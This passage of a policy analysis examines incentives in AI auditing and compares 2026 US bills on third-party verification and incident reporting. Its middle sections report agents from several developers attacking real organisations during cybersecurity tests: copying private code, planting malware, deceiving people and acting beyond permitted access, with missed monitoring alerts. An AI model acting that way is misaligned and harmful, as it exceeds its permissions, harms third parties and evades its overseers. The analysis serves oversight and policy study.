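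A common fund could do this if its managers, rather than the developer, chose the auditor. Anthropic supports pooled or government funding in the long term, but is paying Accenture directly for now because it considers the work urgent. If developers paid into the fund but still chose their own auditors, the $800,000 penalty would remain. A well-designed fund would reduce the pressure on an evaluator to please one developer, but evaluators would still share an interest in more testing overall and a bigger fund.

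Fathom wants the government to license evaluators, and Freedman told CNBC that without government oversight they might start "rubber-stamping" to keep developers' custom. But AI Frontiers points out that under the main American proposals, developers would typically still choose and pay the licensed verifiers. The threat of losing a licence helps only if the government can recognise a bad audit, and supporters of private verifiers often assume that officials know too little to regulate AI directly. Officials who can't audit a model themselves could still compare several audits of it, but developers would then have to pay for more audits.

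AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that overlooks a danger may have to pay for the damage, so it has a reason to inspect carefully. But its losses stop at the policy limit, which weakens that incentive for the largest disasters. For example, a flaw that adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a $20 billion disaster adds $200 million a year in expected harm. An insurer that covers damage up to $500 million would bear only $5 million of that. If insisting on a repair would lose the insurer more than $5 million in business, it would be better off financially keeping quiet. Insurance should therefore work better for moderate, fairly common accidents than for the catastrophes that many advocates of AI audits fear most.

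Insurers also need information before they can set a price. Freedman and Hadfield argue that insurers lack a trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic AI risks, so they would need independent verification before offering coverage. Insurers would also have a reason to lobby for compulsory insurance, just as auditors have a reason to lobby for compulsory audits.

A legal mandate can weaken the tests. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, worries that companies will do the minimum needed to comply, and that assessors will find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes. The California legislator Bauer-Kahan thinks instead that strong requirements would stop companies from testing merely for show. Both could be right, because a law may force a careless developer to do some testing but lead a careful one to treat its tests as a formality.

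Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists has another proposal that would cost much less than a new fund or an insurance scheme. She wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge the quality of their work. An evaluator that exaggerated a danger to create more business, or softened a finding to keep a client, would then risk being exposed by a competitor. But the competitor would need enough detail to repeat the test, and developers still decide much of what evaluators may publish.

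## Whose interests show in the text of the laws?

The text of a bill partly determines who chooses the auditor, who pays, and what the auditor may publish. These terms alone are weak evidence of industry influence. A clause that suits developers may be there because they asked for it, a legislator thought it sensible, or somebody copied it from an older bill. Changes between drafts are better evidence, since somebody must have wanted each change, although we often can't find out who.

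The table compares the main American texts, using the June 2024 version of SB 1047 and the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act.

| Text | Who must comply | Who may audit | Who chooses and pays | What the developer receives | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Auditors with state accreditation, from 2028 | The developer, by implication | No legal protection | No certificate, so no commercial or public use of the model |
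| SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed) | Nobody has to buy an audit | Auditors on a state registry, some of whom can qualify as IVOs | Whoever wants the audit | Possible evidence of care in a lawsuit | No liability merely for missing the state's standards |
| Illinois SB 315 (signed) | Developers of large models with annual revenue above $500 million | Third parties that follow accepted auditing standards | The developer | No obvious legal protection | State officials can see the report, and the public sees a summary |
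| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Large developers, with extra duties for very large ones | Any competent third party for compliance, a licensed IVO for adequacy | The developer | Freedom from new state duties on the same subjects | Publication, fines for breaking its own plan, and suspension of a model if the danger is imminent |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Six companies that signed | Outside auditors, none of them a common government appointee | Presumably each company | No legal protection | No legal penalty |

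All of these texts leave the choice of auditor to the developer. That suits developers, but it also has a public-interest rationale, because auditors see secrets that a rival or a foreign government would want. The FRONTIER Act would bar developers and auditors from holding financial interests in each other, and bar developers from tying the fee to the findings. But a developer could still hire a different auditor the next year, which created the $800,000 penalty for a critical report in the earlier example.

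### Who has to comply

SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic) and over $100 million in computing power to train, according to a legislative analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). Its successor, SB 53, also has a revenue threshold. In July 2025 the same committee proposed setting it at $100 million a year to avoid overburdening start-ups, according to its *SB 53* (2025). The threshold had risen to $500 million by the time Newsom signed the law. The increase helped middle-sized developers but not the largest, which is evidence against the idea that the largest were using the law to burden small competitors.

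The federal bill's size threshold changed to include spending on AI development as well as revenue. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of June 2026, covered developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Under the bill that followed in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer counts as large if over three years it has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large developer has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

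The two approaches cover different companies. A start-up that spent $3 billion of its investors' money in three years and earned $60 million would need a federal audit but not the Illinois one. The reverse could be true of an established company that earned $2 billion a year and spent $900 million on AI over the three years. Developers with high revenue might welcome a rule that also covers rivals with rich investors and few customers. But the spending test also makes sense for safety, because a model's danger doesn't depend on how well it sells. And since the bill's heaviest duties fall only on very large developers, it would be a poor way for those developers to burden anyone else.

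The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If better methods halved the computing power needed to train a dangerous model, the official couldn't lower the threshold to cover such a model. This fits the interests of developers just below the thresholds, while evaluators would lose possible clients. It also reassures small companies that an official won't bring them under the law later, but it is hard to defend on safety grounds. SB 1047 would have let a state agency revise the computing threshold from 2027, though not the $100 million floor.

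### California's audits without a duty to buy them

The Assembly privacy committee, which Bauer-Kahan chairs, tried twice to add mandatory audits to Wiener's bills. In June 2024 it proposed that from 2028 a developer would need a certificate from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a model covered by SB 1047. In July 2025 it added annual audits to SB 53, starting in 2030 so that the small auditing industry would have time to grow. Either requirement would have guaranteed evaluators a market and given them several years to prepare for it. But the second proposal followed the recommendations of an expert group that Newsom had convened after he vetoed SB 1047. Evaluators may have advised the group or the committee, but legislators and the governor's own experts had adopted the idea.

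The audit requirement was removed from SB 53 before it passed. Audit requirements were also removed from bills on health software and companion chatbots, and by July 2026 California had not enacted any requirement for independent AI audits, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Bauer-Kahan had proposed audits both for software that makes important decisions about people and for chatbots that children use. Proposing one instrument for several problems is a sign of an instrument constituency. However, she does not sell audits, and her 2025 chatbot bill would also have kept children from using some chatbots at all.

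The committee thought that the main obstacle was the lack of rules about who may audit. It relied on a letter against AB 1405, Bauer-Kahan's bill for a registry of auditors, in which the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, TechCA and CCIA complained that AI auditing had no proper standards or professional discipline. This was true and a reasonable objection to compulsory audits. But when SB 813 proposed a commission to write such standards, TechNet opposed it, and the Chamber said it would do the same unless legislators amended the bill. TechNet feared conflicting rules in different states, and the Chamber doubted that seven people could know enough about every industry. Each objection has some merit, but together they suggest that at least TechNet would have found a reason to oppose audits whatever the proposal.

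Press accounts differ on who was behind the two bills that Newsom signed. State Senator Jerry McNerney wrote SB 813. Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1405, with Wiener as coauthor, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1405* (2025). CIO Dive calls McNerney the sponsor of SB 813, but a California bill's sponsor is usually the outside group that asks for it, and the committee names Fathom as the sponsor. The laws create a voluntary system of review, according to a news report on McNerney's office website. They therefore give auditors a registry and the prospect of official standards but don't guarantee them customers.

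According to AI Frontiers, an early version of SB 813 would have shielded developers from lawsuits over harm if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state attorney general. The version of 16 June 2026 contained no such shield. On 1 July McNerney agreed to a much weaker clause, under which an audit would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. A developer could show a jury a good audit, and presumably an injured person could show a bad one. The committee attributes the July clause to feedback from unnamed stakeholders, so we don't know who asked for it. We also don't know who had the shield removed. Connecticut reached a similar compromise in 2026 with a pilot scheme for up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it.

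The loss of the shield hurt evaluators as well as developers. The developer in the earlier example expects to pay $20 million a year in damages and can buy an audit for $5 million. A complete shield would leave it $15 million better off, so it would buy the audit without a mandate. Without the shield, a good audit that reduced expected damages by a tenth would save it $2 million, leaving it $3 million worse off overall. A liability shield can therefore create demand for audits without forcing anyone to buy them. The public-interest argument for the shield is that careless developers would submit to inspection, and the argument against it is that victims would bear the losses from any mistakes. The shield was dropped even though both Fathom and developers had an interest in keeping it.

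Other July amendments would please accountants. One gave a seat on the seven-member commission to a practising accountant with experience of AI work, in place of the president of the state accountancy board. Others rewrote the minimum standard partly in terms of "internal controls", a phrase from financial auditing, and required the commission to consider accountancy bodies' standards. Companies could also reuse reports they had prepared for similar rules, which would save developers money and might help firms that already audit them. There are good public reasons for these changes, since accountants have long experience with conflicts of interest, and duplicate audits waste money. The bill's registered supporters included Eticas, a company that audits algorithms, but no accountancy firms.

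We know who asked for one of the amendments. Encode, an advocacy group, wanted the legislature to share the power to appoint commissioners, and McNerney amended the bill to give legislative leaders two of the governor's appointments. Companies that develop or use AI kept two of the seven seats.

### What the FRONTIER Act offers evaluators

The June draft would have made every covered developer hire a licensed IVO twice a year to check whether the developer followed its safety plan and whether the plan was adequate. In July the sponsors split these checks, so that every large developer would need an annual compliance audit, but the auditor would not need a licence. Only very large developers would need an IVO to judge whether their plans were adequate.

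This change took work away from licensed verifiers and opened some of it to anyone with enough expertise, including accountancy firms that hire specialists. We would expect the opposite if Fathom, which helped draft language for the bill, had been able to write whatever suited its scheme. The public-interest reason for the change is cost, because a developer that spends $1 billion over three years is unlikely to need the same scrutiny as one that spends ten times as much.

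Much of the audit clause seems to come from Illinois. Both texts list, in the same order, seven things that the auditor's report must contain, from a description of compliance to the lead auditor's signature. One difference favors developers. The Illinois auditor, according to the committee's summary, checks whether the developer has complied with the law, whereas the federal auditor would check whether it had complied with its own published plan. A cautious developer that promised a lot could do worse in a federal audit than a careless one that promised little. The IVO's separate judgement of adequacy would correct this for very large developers, and federal minimum requirements for the plans might help with other developers.

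An IVO would decide how often to report on a developer, but would have to do so at least every six months. Each additional report could mean additional fees, which might give the IVO a reason to report more often than necessary. However, a fixed schedule would not suit models that change between reports. The developer could also choose an IVO that rarely reported more often than the minimum, so the clause might lead to too few reports instead of too many.

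The clearest benefit to evaluators is immunity from most lawsuits. People could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed only if the IVO's willful misconduct had caused a death or serious injury, so property loss alone would not be enough. The victim would need "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases, and an IVO that had followed the rules would by definition not be liable. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes no similar protection for developers.

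Some immunity may be necessary. Suppose an IVO earns $5 million a year from a developer and has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of missing a flaw that causes a $10 billion disaster. If it had to pay for the damage, its expected cost would be $10 million a year, twice its fee, and a small nonprofit would have to refuse the work. But immunity also removes a reason to be careful. If extra checks costing $1 million would halve the risk, they would save the public $5 million a year in expected damage. The IVO might lose its licence after a disaster, and with it $50 million in fees over ten years, but halving a one-in-a-thousand chance of that loss is worth only $25,000 to it.

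A cap on damages would have kept more of the incentive to be careful while still letting small organisations take part. Full immunity with such a narrow exception fits evaluators' interests better than the public's. But evaluators may not have asked for it, since a legislator worried that nobody would apply for a licence might have written the same clause.

The bill also contains less conspicuous provisions that affect the two groups:

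| Provision | Whose interest it fits | Public-interest reason |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants for a licence propose their own tests and methods | Evaluators, especially established ones | Congress can't keep a list of tests up to date |
| The government receives an IVO's report at the same time as the developer | Neither | The developer can't have it toned down first |
| An IVO loses its licence if a model it verified proves inadequately protected, unless it had warned the developer and proposed a remedy | Neither | IVOs have a reason to report problems |
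| The government need not release IVO reports under freedom-of-information law | Developers | Reports may contain trade secrets or help attackers |
| IVOs may subcontract to specialists but remain responsible | Evaluators | Few organisations can test for every danger |
| Congress's auditors report each year on the market for IVOs and its independence from AI companies | Neither | Congress can find out whether capture is happening |

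A developer whose precautions were found inadequate would have two weeks to tell the IVO what it planned to do, and the IVO would give its opinion on the plan. Federal rules might later require more. The finding would not by itself bring a fine, but refusing access or failing to respond could cost the developer up to $1 million a day. If the IVO believed that a catastrophe was imminent, it would have to refer the case within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

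Even the power to suspend a model comes with limits that protect developers. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order. No other federal official could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. Developers had reason to value such limits after the administration's interventions in June 2026. The public gains a way to stop a dangerous model and some protection against officials who might use that power for other purposes.

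### Preemption, from a freeze to a floor

Preemption would be developers' main benefit from the bill, and it is also the part that has changed most. The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft would have displaced a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and parts of another on marking AI-generated content. Neither law deals with catastrophic risk, so developers would have escaped duties that the draft did not replace. Labour unions, consumer advocates and a commission of House Democrats objected within hours, according to Tech Times.

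The July bill was narrower. It would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. It would have left in place rules for companies that use AI, laws that protect children and laws that apply to everyone. In a press release on Capitol Releases, the sponsors say they narrowed preemption during seven weeks of feedback, and they welcome the support of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group. Industry didn't get everything it might have wanted, but the official summary mentions no three-year limit, so the smaller ban may have been meant to last longer. The wording was also unclear, because the clause covers "new" obligations while the summary lists as targets the California, New York and Illinois safety laws, which legislators had already passed.

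On 19 November Trahan's office proposed what it calls "floor preemption". States could keep or pass laws more protective than the federal one, but the federal law would override weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In the earlier example, replacing ten state audits with one federal audit saved a developer $45 million a year. If three of those states required stricter audits of their own, the developer would pay for four audits and save $30 million. It would also have less certainty, because somebody would have to decide whether each state's law was stricter.

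The Democrats had won both houses of Congress two weeks before Trahan's outline appeared. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The election seems a better explanation for the new clause than anything developers or evaluators did. The timing also suggests that preemption was in the July bill partly to keep Republican votes, whatever developers thought of it. Obernolte's public reason was to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The industry gives the same reason, but it is sound, because repeating an audit in slightly different forms for each state would cost money without making a model proportionally safer.

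On the evaluators' side, AVERI also wanted a change. In a statement on Capitol Releases, it praised the July bill but asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Whatever its interest in audits, AVERI was right that developers might otherwise have had a period with no compulsory audits, since the federal ones would start a year after the law passed and IVO assessments a year after the first licence.

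### Voluntary texts

The White House accord appeals to developers because they keep control of the audits and might persuade Congress that mandatory ones are unnecessary, but it gives them no preemption or immunity. Evaluators could gain some contracts but no right of access. The public benefits sooner than it would from a law, provided the companies keep their promises.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary too, but developers that sign it have a simpler way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code commits them to have qualified outside evaluators test their most capable models, with two exceptions. A developer may skip the outside tests if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early for a suitable evaluator and failed to find one. Both exceptions save developers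 time and money. The second is also reasonable while evaluators are scarce, because it stops a handful of them from holding up a release or charging whatever they like. But a developer that didn't want scrutiny could abuse it by setting conditions that no evaluator would accept.

### Incident reporting

Incident reporting creates much less work for evaluators than audits do, so evaluators' commercial interests explain less of its appeal. The American bills differ mainly in how quickly developers must report incidents and whether they must report those that haven't yet hurt anyone.

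| Text | Who reports | What | To whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | Developers of covered models | Unrequested actions by a model, stolen or escaped weights, failed controls or misuse, if they raise the risk of grave harm | A new state agency | 72 hours |
| SB 53, July 2025 version | Large developers | Stolen weights, catastrophic harm, harmful loss of control, or a model's deception of its developer to evade controls | The state attorney general | 15 days; 24 hours to law enforcement if a threat is imminent |
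| Federal draft, June 2026 | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Critical safety incidents | Federal and state regulators | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Every developer of a frontier model | Stolen weights, catastrophic harm, any loss of control, or deception that raises catastrophic risk | The new Under Secretary, and state attorneys general who opt in | 72 hours; 24 hours to law enforcement if death or serious injury is imminent |

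Apart from its audits, Illinois's law largely follows SB 53, according to the Assembly committee. The European code gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for most other serious harm.

Between June and July 2026, the federal sponsors cut the usual reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. They also extended the reporting duty to every company that trains a model above the computing threshold, regardless of revenue. Both changes made the bill harder on developers. A shorter deadline gives other companies more time to protect themselves, but a report filed after three days will contain more guesses than one filed after two weeks. To address this, the July bill lets developers amend their reports.

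The definition became broader too. In the July 2025 version of SB 53, a loss of control counted only if it caused injury, death or damage. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition, so a developer would have to report a model that escaped but caused no harm. Developers would most like to keep this sort of near miss quiet, though others could learn the most from it. Deception counts only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, which leaves the developer some room for judgement. The penalty for not reporting is up to $1 million a day.

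Secrecy is the main concession to developers. They would report confidentially, and from 2028 Congress and the President would get an annual summary that names no companies. Large developers would also send the government a confidential summary every three months of the risks from models they use internally. Confidentiality may encourage frank reports, and publishing some details could help attackers. But the bill doesn't require anyone to publish even the annual summary, so customers might never learn which developer had the most accidents. Evaluators would get some work, because the Under Secretary could order a very large developer to have a fresh assessment after a serious incident. Trahan's November outline would widen incident reporting further. It would also add audits where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to Lau and colleagues.

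The 72-hour reporting period begins when a developer has enough facts to believe that an incident has happened. Anthropic took months to notice that its models had broken into three companies, and under this rule it would still have had three days to report after it found out. A developer that monitored its models badly could therefore report very little and still obey the law. An auditor or government inspector who checked the monitoring could catch this.

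## How much demand comes from incidents and public opinion?

In 2026 AI agents attacked real organisations during safety tests, and people who wanted outside checks on developers soon cited the attacks to support their case. The attacks probably created some of the demand for mandates, but they can't have created all of it, because legislators and much of the public wanted compulsory testing before they heard about the attacks.

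### Bills and polls that came before the break-in

| Date | Incidents | Polls, bills and official bodies | Companies' positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | | | OpenAI's chief executive suggests licensing and testing |
| August to September 2024 | | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | OpenAI opposes the bill; Anthropic cautiously favours it |
| July 2025 | | After California's expert report, a committee adds audits to SB 53; they don't survive | |
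| Spring 2026 | Claude models start breaking into outside organisations; nobody notices | About three in four Californians want required testing | |
| June 2026 | OpenAI's monitoring raises an early alert | First federal draft with compulsory audits | OpenAI backs voluntary federal testing |
| 6 July | | Illinois enacts SB 315, with compulsory audits | |
| 11 to 13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | | |
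| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | | |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible | | |
| 23 July | | Sponsors introduce the FRONTIER Act | |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three incidents | | |
| August | The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI and Meta disclose more incidents | | Anthropic endorses California's two laws on auditors |
| September | | Newsom signs those laws; nearly 30 countries call for independent evaluation | OpenAI supports compulsory federal audits |
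| November | | NBC exit poll; Trahan proposes a stricter FRONTIER Act | |

Illinois enacted its law five days before the break-in began, so the break-in can't have caused it. The June federal draft also required audits. Its sponsors spent seven weeks collecting feedback, then introduced the revised version, the FRONTIER Act, two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the break-in. They might have made a late change in response, perhaps to the rule on reporting a loss of control that hurts nobody, but they wouldn't have had time to write the bill.

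California's demand for testing is even older. Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that lawmakers had spent several years moving towards agreement on testing before release, and the station traces calls for AI testing and monitoring back most of a decade.

The dates don't show why OpenAI changed its position between June and September, because the Illinois law and the introduction of the FRONTIER Act came in the same months as the break-in. They also don't show why legislators already wanted audits before July. The legislators may have foreseen the danger, or evaluators may have persuaded them.

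The incidents could still have won votes for existing proposals. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on AI risk, thinks the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation did more than any other events to build support in Congress. Coxon was an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone. Wiblin wants strict regulation and isn't a neutral judge, but his account fits the dates, since the bills already existed when the events happened.

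An incident can't affect demand until people know about it. Claude models broke into an outside organisation as early as April, but Anthropic looked for such cases only after OpenAI's disclosure in July. OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face partly because Hugging Face had already announced it. Without Hugging Face's announcement, the public might have learned about several other incidents much later or not at all.

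### Who found the incidents, and who checked the accounts

Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems itself, using AI tools that look for unusual activity. It published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) before it knew whose agents were responsible. When OpenAI (2026) took responsibility, it wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The team did notice suspicious activity on OpenAI's systems on 19 July, but by then Hugging Face had stopped the attack and made it public.

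Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes earlier warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. According to OpenAI's August technical report, in late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about a test, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. Another alert on 5 July led OpenAI to shut down a compromised system, but it resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later. These events are a good argument for having an outsider check how a developer handles its alerts.

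| Incident | Harm | Who discovered it | Who disclosed it | Who verified it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Agents reached internal data and credentials and copied four private code repositories; Hugging Face found no tampering with public models | Hugging Face; OpenAI later traced it to its own models | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | The two companies' records matched; CrowdStrike, a security company, checked key findings for OpenAI; METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour |
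| Claude models at three organisations, from April | Credentials and access to several hundred rows of data at one; malicious software on 15 systems, including a security company's; a compromised application at a third | Anthropic | Anthropic | Irregular, which had run the tests, took part in the review; METR's review was still only planned at the end of August |
| AISI's tests, July | No real-world harm found; agents tried to deceive real people and add malicious code to a public project | AISI | AISI | GitHub, which hosts the project, confirmed violations of its terms; AISI planned a review by METR |
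| OpenAI, Meta and Google models in Irregular's tests | A compromised website in OpenAI's case and a breached company in Meta's; Google's models stopped when they recognised a real website | Irregular told Meta about its case | Each developer | Irregular investigated itself |

The Hugging Face attack is the best documented because the victim and the company responsible both had records of it. Some of the credentials OpenAI found in its agents' files were ones Hugging Face had already replaced after the attack. Hugging Face's own investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server, so the company might have identified the source even if OpenAI had kept quiet.

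The outside investigation was narrower than its publicity might suggest. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR did not check OpenAI's account of the incident. METR was not paid, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

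METR also admits that it worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. It says this worry affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. This rare admission confirms that wanting future access can influence even a donor-funded evaluator's report, at least in its wording.

There is much less outside evidence of what Claude models did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had attacked a real organisation. The two victims that Anthropic reached had not noticed the attacks. Freedman and Hadfield claim that we know about the summer's hacking failures only because the companies involved chose to disclose them. That is true of Anthropic's incidents, but Hugging Face disclosed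 the largest attack before OpenAI said anything.

Hugging Face reported the attack to the police and improved its alerts. It also advised other companies to keep a capable AI model ready on their own computers, because commercial models had refused to analyse the attack. This advice suits its business, since Hugging Face hosts models that anyone can download. Still, the main victim of the year's most serious incident asked for better tools for defenders and did not call for audits, which shows that an incident can create demand for safety without creating demand for audits.

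### When a safety test causes the incident

Irregular, an Israeli company that tests unreleased models' hacking abilities, was supposed to keep some of its tests offline. By mistake it left them connected to the internet, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google attacked real targets. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Anthropic accepts some of the blame, since neither it nor Irregular had checked the connection or watched the tests closely enough.

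Freedman and Hadfield cite Anthropic's incidents as a reason to create a market for independent verifiers, but they mention only that "a contractor" had made a mistake. That contractor was an independent evaluator of the kind such a market would attract, so the incidents also show that hiring more outsiders to run dangerous tests creates a risk. They don't refute the case for outside scrutiny, because an auditor with a different job, such as checking Anthropic's monitoring, might still have caught the problem.

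More testing can also produce more incidents even if models become no more dangerous. Suppose that one test in 10,000 leads to an attack on a real organisation. Then 100,000 tests would cause about ten attacks, and 200,000 would cause about twenty. Anyone who counted only the attacks would think the danger had doubled and might ask for still more tests, which could cause more attacks.

Rates are better evidence than counts, but only when evaluators run tests under similar conditions. Anthropic found attacks in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, and some tasks appeared to have no legitimate solution when they did. We therefore can't use these rates to estimate how often a model would attack someone in ordinary use.

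Ordinary use is probably much safer than these tests, in which developers and evaluators switch off many safeguards to find out what a model can do. OpenAI reports that the tendency to compromise computer systems can fall more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls, and Anthropic believes its usual safeguards would have blocked the attacks, though both companies are describing their own products. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* reports that some security experts also found the press coverage too dramatic, since the models' task was to look for weaknesses. But the attacks had real victims, and developers will keep running models without the usual safeguards. The incidents therefore support rules on what developers and evaluators do with unreleased models more than rules on finished products.

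Irregular's conduct after the incidents is a further reason to regulate evaluators. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that the company declined to say whether other clients were affected. Its August account gave no total. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained that an outside reader could not test any of its claims, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Irregular also wrote that it had no evidence that any customer's systems had been breached, but that statement did not cover the organisations its customers' models had attacked, which weren't customers.

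Irregular explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it waited for all the relevant customers to comment publicly before it published. That was polite to the customers, but it let them decide when the public would hear from their evaluator. Google's case became public only later. The American bills would require developers, not evaluators, to report incidents, so an evaluator could still wait for its customers to comment first.

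Irregular doesn't seem to have lost much business. Its chief technology officer, Omer Nevo, says that it lost no clients and that its relationships with them grew stronger, according to Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm*. He has an obvious reason to say so, but OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they were still working with the company. They may have few alternatives with the same skills, and Irregular fixed the fault quickly. In any case, its customers did little to punish it for an accident that mainly hurt other people.

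AISI, a government body, also had an accident, so public ownership doesn't prevent accidents. But its security team noticed the problem while the tests were running and stopped the tests within an hour of the alert. AISI published the number of incidents and the names of the models, and contacted the people affected. Irregular published none of this. Two cases are too few to show whether governments make better evaluators, though AISI had no customers to wait for.

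Since the incidents, several organisations have proposed standards for tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what the company now asks of every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Testers must check that the test environment is closed, confirm that the task is possible, tell the model what is off limits and monitor it in real time. These precautions are sensible, but they also mean that the company whose models are being tested sets some of the testers' rules, which is a reason for someone else to write the standards eventually.

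Epoch AI, a research organisation, proposed its own standards after the evaluator Trajectory Labs ran a test in October in which agents targeted Epoch's live website. Epoch wants evaluators to get consent before a test, monitor it and report fully afterwards. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, argues that each side was open about what happened because it knew the other would publish, and that this did more for standards than any bill. That can work when the victim knows about the attack, but the two victims Anthropic reached had not known about theirs.

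Evaluators have also used the incidents to ask for a bigger role. The Decoder reports that after its six days at OpenAI, METR called for outside investigations, which could take weeks or months, to trace an agent's misbehaviour back to its training. Such a request is typical of an instrument constituency, but it also addressed a real gap, because METR's first investigation had excluded the earlier incidents in training. Lahav and AISI both argue that the best way to test some models' hacking abilities may be to give them controlled access to the internet. They may be right, but getting better evidence about the danger this way would make the tests riskier.

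### What the polls asked

Three surveys often come up in the American debate. News reports and commentary give only their headline results, paraphrase the questions and omit the sample sizes.

| Survey | Sponsor | Date | People surveyed | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie California survey | Carnegie Endowment | Spring 2026 | Californians | Roughly three in four say the government should require testing of advanced AI models |
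| Exit poll | NBC | November 2026 | Voters in the congressional elections | More than half say AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates |
| National poll cited by Wiblin | Not named | Not given | Americans | Four in five want the government to keep AI safety rules even if development slows |

The Carnegie result is the most relevant because it concerns a mandate and predates the summer's disclosures. But the question, as Jefferson Public Radio paraphrases it, mentions no drawbacks. Testing sounds good, and people tend to agree with a proposal when a pollster offers no alternative. Mentioning higher prices or delays to useful products might have lowered support, but probably would not have eliminated it.

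The question also doesn't specify who would do the testing. Suppose 75 out of 100 people want the government to require testing, and of those 75, 35 want a government laboratory to do it, 20 want licensed private companies and 20 don't mind. Someone who sells audits could truthfully tell a legislator that 75 of the 100 want testing, even though only 20 prefer private auditors.

Sponsors can influence such results without falsifying anything, by choosing the questions, their order and which answers to publicise. A question could describe the same auditors as "independent experts" or as "companies paid by AI developers", and the first phrase sounds better. Fathom's grant to Carnegie is one reason to read the full questionnaire before relying on the result.

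The national poll seems more demanding because it mentions a downside, slower development, but many respondents may not have seen that as a downside. Wiblin also reports that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and only 2% too slowly. The word "keep" may also raise support, since it suggests that the rules already exist and that the alternative is to abolish them. Respondents who want "safety rules" may have had quite different rules in mind. Wiblin puts support among Republicans at almost 80%, so the result, if accurate, doesn't depend on one party.

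The exit poll is the least informative about testing. It combined AI with data centres, which some voters may dislike because of electricity prices or noise. A voter could also have cared a lot about AI and wanted less regulation. Lau and colleagues conclude that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy, which is reasonable if it means only that voters want Congress to pay attention. Wiblin, who would like Congress to do much more, thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for voters' backlash.

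We can't tell from these surveys how far the incidents changed people's minds. A pollster would have to ask similar groups the same question before and after July 2026 to measure that. The Carnegie survey and the exit poll fall on either side of that month, but they used different questions and sampled different populations.

### Support from people with no audits to sell

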